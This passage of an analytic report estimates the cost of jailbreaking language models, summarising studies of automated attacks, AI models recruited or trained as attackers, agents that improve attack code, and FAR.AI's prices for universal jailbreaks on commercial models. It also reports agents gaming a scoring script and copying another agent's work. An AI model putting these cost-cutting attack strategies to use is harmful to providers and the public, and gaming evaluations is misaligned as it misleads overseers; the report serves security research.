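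ReNeLLM's four queries understate its cost because it also makes many calls to an attacker model, which He and colleagues counted separately. To break 60% of JailbreakBench requests on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one query and an average of 17.5 attacker calls per request. PAIR needed up to 13 queries but averaged only 7.1 attacker calls, and so about 7.1 queries, since it makes one attacker call per query. ReNeLLM therefore uses about six fewer queries and ten more attacker calls than PAIR, which makes it cheaper as long as an attacker call costs less than about 60% of a query. That is nearly always the case with a small attacker model and a large commercial target, and ReNeLLM's advantage is greater if each query also carries some risk of a ban.

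Most of these targets are old or small. He and colleagues ran a second test on models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 queries per request and a stricter judge. Best-of-N succeeded 33% and 36% of the time on two open-weight models from OpenAI, but averaged only 7% on the three commercial models. TAP and ReNeLLM averaged about 35%.

The team then combined parts of earlier attacks that needed few queries into a new attack, which had a success rate of 85% on GPT-5, 80% on Gemini and 46% on Claude. It took between eight and ten queries per success on GPT-5 and Gemini and more than 30 on Claude, where the provider's filter also blocked about 40% of the queries. The old methods had needed many more queries on newer models, but this fairly simple recombination reversed much of that increase.

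### From a published paper to a working attack

An attacker who reads about a method still has to make it work. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into running code, and reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. In a sample of 12, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack, most of them repeated text, which providers usually bill at a discount. At the GPT-4o prices that Liu and colleagues quote, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, each attack would cost between about $10 and $39 before any discount.

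This corrects the invented example in the previous section, in which publishing a method removed the whole development cost. Some of that cost remains, but apparently only tens of dollars.

The copies' success rates were also close to the published ones, differing by an average of 5.7 percentage points in either direction. For five attacks, the team built one version from the paper alone and another with the original researchers' code. Average success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it.

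Fang and colleagues then compared success with the number of tokens each attack used per harmful request. PAIR and the multi-turn method GTA succeeded often but used far more tokens than ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR, which had competitive success rates. Unlike He and colleagues, Fang and colleagues let each attack keep the budget from its own paper, so they compared the attacks as published. Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, since a small attacker model's tokens can be much cheaper than the target's. Liu and colleagues estimate that one round of rewriting costs about a thirty-sixth as much as the GPT-4o query that follows it.

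The same tests show why an average over attacks is a poor measure of safety. The 30 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 29.5% of requests on average, but individual success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. An attacker can choose the best attack, so the relevant cost is the cost of finding and running that attack.

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, collected 70 known jailbreaks and treated choosing among them as a bandit problem, in which the odds of each option are unknown and have to be learned by trying it. Their software tries one jailbreak per request and gradually shifts towards those that work. The trial run covered 9,036 requests with about one query each, while testing every jailbreak on every request would have taken more than 630,000 queries.

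The best version, given five picks for each of 1,239 new requests, succeeded on an average of 97% of them across 15 open-weight models. Including the trial run, it needed at most about 13 queries per success. An attacker can also run the trial on a different model, using their own hardware instead of paying a provider. Choices learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model worked on 87% of requests to the 27-billion-parameter one, two points less than with a full trial on the larger model.

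The 97% success rate overstates the method's effect, because the models complied with 44% of the requests without a jailbreak. The team also reports success of about 50% using only the ten worst jailbreaks in the library, which is hardly better than asking directly. In a small test on Grok, a hosted model, choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 21% of the time. The method clearly saves queries, but we can't infer from its results on open-weight models what it would cost to attack a well-defended service.

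### Diminishing returns and the standard of success

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues studied what an attacker gains from extra attempts. In their method, an attacker model evolves its attempts over up to 100 rounds, guided by a judge that scores each reply from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

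On the weaker targets, most of the gains came early. Qwen3 8B gave at least one reply scoring 4 or higher to each of the 50 test requests within ten attempts. On gpt-oss-120b, the most resistant of the four targets, the share of requests that drew such a reply rose from 40% at ten attempts to 74% at 50 and 90% at 100. The team concludes that large budgets are often inefficient.

However, the conclusion depends on what one counts. The number of new successes falls partly because fewer requests are left, and an attacker can stop trying requests that have already worked. The table below assumes that the attacker drops each request once it reaches the standard, and shows the maximum number of attempts that each new success on gpt-oss-120b could have taken.

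| Attempts per request | New requests at score 4 or 5 | Most attempts per new success | New requests at score 5 | Most attempts per new success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20 | 25 | 14 | 36 |
| 11 to 50 | 17 | 71 | 9 | 160 |
| 51 to 100 | 8 | 81 | 13 | 104 |

By the lower standard, the cost of a success roughly triples after the first ten attempts and then hardly changes. By the stricter standard, the last 50 attempts produced more successes than the 40 before them. With only 50 requests, these differences could be partly luck, but they are no reason to think that an attacker who needs complete instructions would stop at 50 attempts.

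Attackers can also do much of this searching where the provider can't see it. The team took 40 successful attacks on gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, and sent them unchanged to hosted models. The attacks worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, an attacker could do the expensive searching on a downloaded model and then pay the provider for one or two queries per success.

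### A jailbreak for less than two cents

Published prices deserve the same scrutiny as success rates. Liu and colleagues say that their attack, TrojFill, costs "less than 2 cents per jailbreak" on GPT-4o. Their calculation adds $0.00014 for preparation to five rounds, each with $0.00010 for the attacker model and $0.00358 for the query:

0.00014 + 5 × (0.00010 + 0.00358) ≈ $0.0185

This is the price of one complete five-round attempt on one request, whether or not it works. For GPT-4o, the cost per success is only slightly higher, at 1.9 cents with the paper's success rate of 97% and 2.1 cents with the 87.5% that Fang and colleagues got when they reproduced the attack. The true figure may be lower, since many requests succeed in the first round and don't need the other four. On a model where the attack worked 5% of the time, each success would cost 37 cents at the same price per attempt.

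The formula's larger omissions are the researchers' work in developing the attack, their failed ideas, and the checking of replies. It also assumes that nobody closes the attacker's account. The previous section's invented figures were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ban per query and $200 to replace an account. With those figures, bans would add an expected cost of $1 over five queries, more than 50 times the published price. Two cents is a fair estimate of the computing bill for running a finished attack on a model from 2024, but not of the cost of breaking a well-monitored model.

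Hughes and colleagues' price is ambiguous in a different way. They report that Best-of-N with 100 attempts costs $9 on GPT-4o and succeeds half the time. A success therefore costs $18 if the $9 covers a single request, or about 11 cents if it covers all 159 requests. The second reading is more likely, because the first implies 9 cents per query, about 25 times Liu and colleagues' estimate for the same model.

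### Whether a jailbroken model gives full-quality help

A cheap jailbreak is worth less if the model's answer is poor. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) studied this loss of quality, called the "jailbreak tax", and evidence of it gave defenders some hope. If stronger safeguards force attackers to use more convoluted jailbreaks that confuse the model, even successful attacks will produce less useful answers. The large drop that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4 is consistent with this.

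Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, argue that the jailbreak tax is disappearing. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave them five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning effort at maximum, lost 7.7% and still beat an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every test. The strongest automated attack lowered Opus's score by only about 2%. Weaker models lose more partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the request, and these models often fail to work out what the question is.

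The results may slightly understate the loss for a real attacker. Zhu and colleagues asked each question in ten ways and reported the best-scoring way for each jailbreak and test. Someone without the answer key couldn't tell which way scored best.

The type of task matters more. Models lost nearly twice as much performance on the test that needed the most reasoning as on the one that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, which requires a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Small losses at each step could add up to a loss of about this size. If a task has six steps that each depend on the last, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right by 7.7%, the chance of finishing falls by 38%.

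Jailbreaks don't always reduce performance much on long tasks, however. OpenAI's CyberGym jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The size of this jailbreak tax seems to depend on the jailbreak, and an attacker with several to choose from can pick one with a small tax. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models not rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. For the cost estimates in this section, a success against a strong model is probably worth close to its full value to the attacker when the task is a single question, and an uncertain amount less when it is a long project.

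## Controlled experiments with AI models as attackers

Most of the experiments so far kept the attacker model fixed, and it was usually a small, cheap one. A stronger model can raise the success rate and also take over work that used to need a skilled person. If it runs the whole conversation with the target, the human attacker saves labour on every attempt. If it is trained on its own successes, it should need fewer attempts. If it writes the software that searches for attacks, people have less research to do.

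### Reasoning models that run the whole attack

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before they answer) a page of instructions and a harmful request. Each model then planned and held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models, with no further human help. Doing this for 70 such requests produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages. Three AI models, two of which were also targets, scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

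The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. This is a reasonable measure for someone who would accept an answer from any model. It is a poor guide to any single model, because results differed enormously between targets. The table covers seven of them.

| Target model | Requests broken by at least one of the four attackers | Messages sent per request broken |
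|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 56 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 65 |
| o4-mini | 34% | 117 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 1,400 |

The last column divides the 2,800 messages that each target received by the number of requests broken. This somewhat overstates the number of messages needed per success, because conversations ran for all ten turns even after a success, and because one attacker, Qwen3 235B, rarely succeeded. It broke only 13% of the requests on at least one target, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its messages often revealed the plan to the target or mistakenly tried to prevent the jailbreak.

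Hagendorff and colleagues call this kind of jailbreaking inexpensive, and a rough estimate supports this for most targets. Providers charge for rereading the conversation at every turn, so the price grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each message and reply is 500 tokens long, a ten-turn conversation makes the target read 50,000 tokens and write 5,000. At the GPT-4o prices quoted in the previous section, that costs about 18 cents. All 280 conversations with GPT-4o would cost $49, or $1.14 for each request broken. At the same prices, each request broken on Claude Sonnet 4 would cost $24.50. The estimate leaves out the attackers' own tokens, which would raise the cost, and providers' discounts for repeated text, which would lower it.

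Some human labour is still needed. The attackers apparently failed when the team gave them only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and the instructions that worked took extensive pretesting. Skilled work has therefore moved from the marginal cost to the fixed cost, because someone has to write good instructions only once and anyone with a copy can then use them.

It is less clear that reasoning ability makes the difference. When the team used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker for ten of the requests, only four of 900 replies (0.4%) got the top score, compared with 2.3% to 7.9% in the main experiment, depending on the subject. But the team tested only one such model, with instructions developed for reasoning models, and Qwen3 235B failed even though it is a reasoning model.

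The team also tried a defence that attached a fixed reminder to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. With this defence, DeepSeek-R1 got the top score on only five of 900 replies. The reminder costs almost nothing to run, but the experiment didn't measure how many honest users it would cause the target to refuse.

### Recruiting models that refuse to attack

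Many of the most capable models are commercial and refuse to help with jailbreaking. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, found that one expert's work can often overcome these refusals. An experienced red teamer at Scale AI wrote a single conversation that got a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an attacker. The same text, unedited, then worked on 10 of 12 other models.

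The recruited models were effective attackers. On 200 HarmBench requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o 97.5% of the time, about as often as experienced human red teamers did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's o3 had the highest success rate against it among the recruited models, at 60.5%, but some existing attacks did better.

The attackers had many attempts to achieve these rates. Each attacker began with its own ideas, then worked through eight strategies written by human experts, with up to ten rounds per strategy and up to six messages per round. A request that never succeeded could take 540 messages. The human strategies helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so expert labour remained more valuable against the harder target. No attacker produced a useful attack in its first round, before it had seen the target's replies, so on a monitored service even a very good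 attacker would probably leave some failed attempts in the provider's records before it succeeded.

Kritz and colleagues could not get two models to act as attackers. One was DeepSeek-R1, which treated its instructions as a request to do the harmful task itself. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, with different instructions, the same model was the most successful attacker of the four. A model may therefore do poorly as an attacker only because nobody has written the right instructions for it yet. Kritz and colleagues similarly describe their results as a lower bound.

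The provider of a hosted attacker model can also watch the attack being planned and close the account, so the person behind the attack risks two accounts instead of one. Neither experiment included this risk in its costs. An open-weight attacker running on the person's own hardware avoids it.

Kritz and colleagues also had models attack copies of themselves. Over 12 months the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. This rate can rise even when newer models are harder to break, if their skill as attackers has grown faster than their resistance.

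### Predicting success from the capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tried to separate these two effects. They ran four known attack methods, including PAIR and TAP, on more than 600 attacker-target pairs drawn from 22 open-weight attackers and 29 targets. They first trained the attackers further not to refuse, so that unwillingness wouldn't look like inability. They tested each pair on 50 HarmBench requests and counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts worked. Their analysis used the most successful method for each pair.

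The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Stronger models were better attackers and also harder targets. For each target, the success rate followed a simple law:

logit(ASR) = *k* × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + *b*

The logit of a fraction *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The difference in square brackets is the capability gap. The median *k* across the targets is 1.73, and the median *b* is −0.79.

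The law is easier to understand in terms of odds. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly has odds of four to one. If the target's odds double and the attacker's stay the same, the odds of a successful attack fall by a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. The table applies the median values to an attacker that scores 62%, about the same as the strongest attacker in the study.

| Target's exam score | Predicted ASR within 25 attempts | Attempts per request broken, if every request gets all 25 |
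|---|---|---|
| 40% | 68% | 37 |
| 50% | 51% | 49 |
| 62% (equal to the attacker) | 31% | 80 |
| 70% | 20% | 130 |
| 80% | 9% | 280 |
| 90% | 2% | 1,100 |

Success thus drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A cheap attacker that never improves gets more expensive to use with each new generation of targets. Panfilov and colleagues apply this relationship to human red teamers, who they assume would score 89.8%. By their formula, such a person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model and 11% against one that scored 95%.

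The same law implies that a deployed model gets cheaper to attack every year, even if nobody invents a new method, because the model stays the same while new open-weight attackers appear. The team therefore recommends that developers retest their deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

If open-weight models improve as fast as the targets do, the formula predicts no change in the cost of attacking the newest models. An attacker that scores 80% should succeed on about 20% of requests against a target that scores 85%, the same rate predicted for an attacker at 62% and a target at 70%. The formula therefore gives no reason to expect automated attacks on new models to die out on their own.

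One result supports these predictions: the curve fitted to a single family of open-weight targets, Qwen2.5, also matched results on closed models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fitting. But there are several reasons for caution.

The law's biggest limitation is that capability is only part of what makes a target resistant. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores implied, probably because of how Meta had trained them to refuse. (Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless questions.) Hagendorff and colleagues' results suggest the same. The same four attackers succeeded on 71% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 3% against Claude Sonnet 4, although both models are from 2025. Newer models also tend to have had more safety training than older ones, so some of the effect that the law attributes to capability may come from that training.

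A better method can also make up for a weaker attacker. TrojFill used a small attacker model and still worked on 97% of requests to GPT-4o. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger methods move the whole curve in the attacker's favour. Their experiments stopped at 25 attempts, so they don't measure what an attacker could gain by continuing.

Lastly, the exam is becoming too easy to distinguish the strongest models reliably. A five-point difference in score, between 90% and 95%, cuts the predicted success rate by almost two thirds, yet a few badly written questions could account for much of those five points. Exam scores also measure persuasion only indirectly. An attacker's success was more closely related to its scores in social-science subjects than to those in science and engineering. A developer that tests its model only for knowledge of chemistry and biology could therefore miss how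 useful it would be for attacking other models.

### Trained attack generators

The capability-gap law may not hold for a weak model trained specifically to attack. Perez and colleagues tried an early version of this training in 2022, and their question-writing model became more successful but very repetitive. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Johnson and colleagues (2025) aimed for variety as well as success. They trained "investigator" models to turn a description of an unwanted behaviour into a range of prompts that bring it about. Part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever worked.

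Li and colleagues compare their approach to amortised inference, which means doing most of the computation once, in training, so that each later case needs little. The attacker accepts a higher fixed cost in return for a lower marginal cost. Their investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of AdvBench, an older public set of harmful requests, but this is a weak test. Hagendorff and colleagues decided against using AdvBench because they found many of its entries redundant or nonsensical.

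In September 2025 the research organisation Transluce published much stronger evidence. It used reinforcement learning to train investigator models, which then attacked commercial models on 48 harmful tasks. They succeeded on 78% of the tasks against GPT-5-main, 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92% against Claude Sonnet 4.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave way to the prompted attackers on only 3% of requests. The two teams used different tasks and standards of success, so we can't conclude that training makes an attacker 30 times better. But a developer shouldn't take resistance to prompted attackers as proof of resistance to trained ones.

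Whether training an attacker is worth the cost depends on the target. Suppose training costs $5,000 (an invented figure) and breaking each request then takes about one 18-cent conversation. Against Claude Sonnet 4, where prompted attackers would spend about $24.50 per broken request, the training pays for itself after a little over 200 requests. Against GPT-4o, where they would spend $1.14, it takes more than 5,000. On these numbers, training makes sense mainly against models that resist cheaper attacks.

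The investment also loses value quickly. Panfilov and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which attack models trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones. If that is still true, an attacker has to pay for training again whenever the developer replaces the target, which currently happens every few months. Reinforcement learning also takes many attempts. On a hosted target, the provider charges for each attempt and may notice the attack. Training against a downloaded model avoids both problems, but the result may not work on the real target.

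More recent work has extended the approach to AI agents, which use tools and take actions. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to jailbreak a tool-using agent. The attacker starts as an ordinary open-weight model and learns only by interacting with the test environment. If this works generally, it removes the skilled work of collecting examples of good attacks for the model to learn from. Agents may also be easier to train against than chatbots, because software can check whether an agent took a forbidden action, while a judge has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

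Researchers don't yet fully understand why reinforcement learning works so well for jailbreaking language models. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) examines the components of the approach to find out which ones matter. Until researchers understand this better, any forecast of how much training a new target would require is probably a guess.

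### Agents that improve attack software

The last kind of labour is research into new attack methods, which *Claudini* (2026) assigns to AI coding agents. Each agent received the code and results of 33 published white-box attacks and a script that scored new attacks under a fixed computing budget. The agent then repeatedly proposed a method, programmed it, ran it and used the result to plan the next attempt.

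One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI for screening messages. The test used 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen during development. The best existing method got 47.5% of them past the classifier. The best methods from two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 got 75% and 80% past, with the same computing budget per attack.

This improvement is useful to an attacker but not dramatic. Raising the success rate from 47.5% to 80% at the same price per attempt cuts the cost per success by about 41%. Each attack had a budget of 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which would take an Nvidia A100 chip about 40 minutes at 40% of its maximum speed. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, each attack would cost roughly $1, and the cost per success would fall from about $2.11 to $1.25.

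The saving on development is probably much larger. To keep the search fast, the agents tested their ideas on a single request, with a budget of 10^15 operations per trial. A run of 100 trials therefore used at most 10^17 operations, a third of what one finished attack could use. The AI agent's tokens presumably cost more than this computation. Developing a method cost $60,000 in the invented example in the section on economic models, and improving a known method in this way should cost far less.

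The methods also worked on targets the agents had never practised on. In a second experiment, agents developed attack software using three small models and a task unrelated to safety. The researchers then ran it against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model that its developers had hardened against prompt injection. The best agent-designed methods succeeded every time, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop attacks cheaply on small models and use expensive computing only on the real target.

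Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. The agents did much worse without the library, when they had only one basic method and internet access. The experiment measured loss, which is lower the closer an attack comes to forcing the target to write a chosen text. Claude's best loss was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 without it, and GPT-5.5's was 1.06 with it and 6.03 without.

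So the agents still depend on human research, but most of it is already public. Turning 33 published methods into a library of code would cost only about $330 to $1,300, at the $10 to $39 per attack estimated in the previous section. An attacker may not even need to pay that, since the *Claudini* team has published its code and the attacks it discovered.

Developers of closed models can't prevent this by having their own agents refuse the work. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and better than GPT-5.5. On a smaller version of the hardened model, Kimi's best method succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 84% for Claude's.

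The agents needed some supervision. Late in one run, when Claude had stopped making real progress, it began to exploit the scoring rules, which improved its score in development but not on the unseen requests. In another run, GPT-5.5 detected a Claude agent working on the same machines and began copying its solutions. The researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. Someone running such a system needs enough skill to recognise a false success, or at least a good set of hidden tests.

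The main limit is that these attacks require the target's weights, so agents of this kind do not directly reduce the cost of attacking a hosted model whose weights are secret. The risk is greater for a company that protects its service with a public classifier, because an attacker can download the same classifier and search for a way past it without querying the company's service. The attack would still have to work on the model behind the classifier.

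### Costs that laboratory attackers don't pay

Researchers risk little by sending thousands of harmful messages to a commercial model, but for an ordinary attacker, bans could easily cost more than everything else. With the invented ban figures from the earlier sections, the expected loss from bans is 20 cents per message, more than ten times the message's price in the GPT-4o estimate above. At the message counts in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, that would come to about $13 per request broken on GPT-4o and $280 on Claude Sonnet 4.

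The real gap between these two models is probably wider, because a refused message is more likely to draw attention. The nine targets refused about 20% of all messages, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused half of those it received. Training an attacker might therefore save more by reducing refusals than by reducing the token bill, provided the provider can't see the training.

The experiments with prompted attackers also largely left out classifiers. They mostly tested how well a model's own training held up, and most of their targets are older than the layered safeguards that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's classifiers add only a fraction to the cost of running a model, so Hagendorff and colleagues seem too pessimistic in thinking that screening every reply with AI judges would be too slow and expensive.

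Judges also make mistakes. The three judges in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment agreed only moderately on exact scores, although their average was very close to that of human raters on a sample of 100 replies. A high score doesn't mean that the instructions in a reply would work, and the team could check only some of them. Kritz and colleagues at first let attackers judge their own success, but the attackers counted far too many successes. The researchers switched to a separate judge, then had a third model recheck the successes before reporting them.

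This problem is harder for an attacker outside the laboratory. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge inside the attack raised the success rate of the attempt it ranked highest, but not the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 attempts worked. A researcher can have all 25 replies checked afterwards, so a cheap judge is good enough. A novice who wants one reliable answer can't tell which of the 25 to trust, and has to pay for a good judge, find an expert or risk acting on a wrong answer.

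The reported results also leave out the work of getting each system to run. For the prompted attackers, this included pretesting the instructions, and Kritz and colleagues had people guide the attackers by hand before they could automate the process. How much of this work a later attacker has to repeat depends on what the researchers publish. Hagendorff and colleagues share their instructions only with researchers who ask, while Kritz and colleagues published their general method and some excerpts. Someone working only from Hagendorff and colleagues' paper knows that the attack is possible but has to redo the pretesting, which may be the most expensive part.

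## Attack prices and expert hours measured on deployed models

A real attacker usually faces a current commercial service with its filters and monitors running. FAR.AI has estimated how many dollars it takes to break such services, and the UK's AI Security Institute has counted the hours of expert work required.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

In the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Most of the blocks were adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500, favouring the blocks that tend to work.

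To save money, the team tested in three stages. It first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). If a combination worked on at least four of the eight in a domain, the team tried it on 24 new requests in that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, the team tried it on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

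| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found, estimated above $14,000 |

Very few requests worked without a jailbreak. Even when the team repeated each one ten times in plain words, Grok 4.5 complied with only 15 of the 360, and the other models with at most one each.

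The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total search cost of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or roughly $4 to $5 per combination. The first stage alone took 40,000 queries per model, so a query to Grok cost at most about nine cents.

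FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this. A jailbreak counts towards the $58 if it is universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What a single attacker would pay

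FAR.AI tested its whole pool, but an attacker would stop at the first success. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes the combinations in random order, screens each one cheaply, and runs a full test only on those that pass. The expected price is roughly:

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The price per query depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the provider charges for it.

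The number of queries per combination depends mostly on screening. To be confident that a combination is universal, the modelled attacker tests it on 103 requests, enough to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one. Running all 103 on every combination would waste most of the money on failures. If the attacker first tries eight requests and continues only when at least four work, the average is 8 + 95*s* queries, where *s* is the share of combinations that pass the screen. If 5% pass, the average is about 13 queries instead of 103.

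The screen rarely discards an effective combination. By the binomial formula, it keeps 97% of combinations that work three quarters of the time and 0.5% of those that work a tenth of the time.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
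| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | none found | none found | none found | none found |

Screening cuts these prices by a factor of about five to eleven. One test query per combination achieves most of the saving, lowering Gemini's median price across the five domains from $3,300 to $323. Three queries lower it to $285, but with 30 the price rises to $979 because the screen itself becomes a large expense. Screening can therefore save an attacker as much as a tenfold fall in the price of a query would.

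The attacker has to try more combinations when working jailbreaks are rarer. If one combination in 50 would pass both tests, the attacker tries 50 on average.

The last factor raises the price when the successful combinations resemble each other. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two combinations as the number of building blocks they share, divided by the total number of distinct blocks across the two. If ten jailbreaks work equally well and every pair has an overlap of one half, they count as 1.8 distinct jailbreaks, and the price rises by a factor of 5.5.

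This correction seems wrong for the report's attacker, who tries combinations in random order and needs only one that works, because that attacker will find one just as quickly whether the ten successes are alike or different. The modelled prices are therefore probably too high for that attacker. Similarity matters more to the developer, who can perhaps fix ten similar jailbreaks at once, and to an attacker who wants a spare for when the first jailbreak stops working.

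The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average price of only $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, which implies about 30 cyber jailbreaks if FAR.AI spent about a fifth of its money on each domain. Yet for the modelled attacker, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains, at $206. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been variations on the same ideas or may have only just reached 75%, and the model gives less weight to both kinds. An attacker's true price in cyber probably lies between the two figures.

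### How much an expert improves the odds

For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of those the expert chose were universal in at least one domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker using the expert's pool would therefore try an average of 1.3 combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, instead of 16, and 2.2 for Gemini, instead of 56. Most of the remaining cost would be the full test to confirm the jailbreak.

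The expert did not tailor the pool to any model, so these rates could probably go higher. The pool also had to include all 23 basic strategies in roughly equal numbers, even the weaker ones, and the expert's skill lay in knowing what to combine with them.

Expert guidance mostly exploited more fully the weaknesses that random search had already found. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the success rates of the random and expert pools had a rank correlation of 0.93. Neither random search nor the expert's 500 combinations produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

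Timm and colleagues do not price the expert's time. Hiring an expert makes little sense for an attacker who wants one jailbreak for Grok 4.5, because $58 buys perhaps an hour of skilled work. Expertise is a better investment for an attacker who expects jailbreaks to be patched and will need many of them. It can also be shared, since anyone who obtains a list of good combinations gets the higher hit rate without the labour.

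### Reasons to doubt the exact prices

The automated judge makes the models look safer than they are. Five of FAR.AI's red teamers checked a sample of 600 replies and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average, so FAR.AI's standard for a universal jailbreak may be much stricter in practice than stated.

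The problem is worst in biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes. An attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average and fail the test. This could help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. The judge probably misses more successes with some jailbreaks than with others, and the biology estimate comes from only 60 successful replies.

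The dollar figures also depend on somewhat arbitrary choices. A stricter standard for "universal" lowers the modelled price because it takes fewer requests to confirm, even though jailbreaks that meet it should be harder to find. By the report's formula, confirming that an attack meets a 60% standard takes 142 requests, while a 90% standard takes only 25. The ranking of the four models never changed when Timm and colleagues varied these settings, so it is more reliable than the prices.

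The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that a simple search can find some of the toolkit's building blocks in about fifteen minutes. But the team adapted most of them because it expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts.

The prices also leave out the cost of bans. The random search needed at least 635 queries for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5. At the invented ban cost of 20 cents per query from the earlier sections, bans would add at least $127 to the $58.

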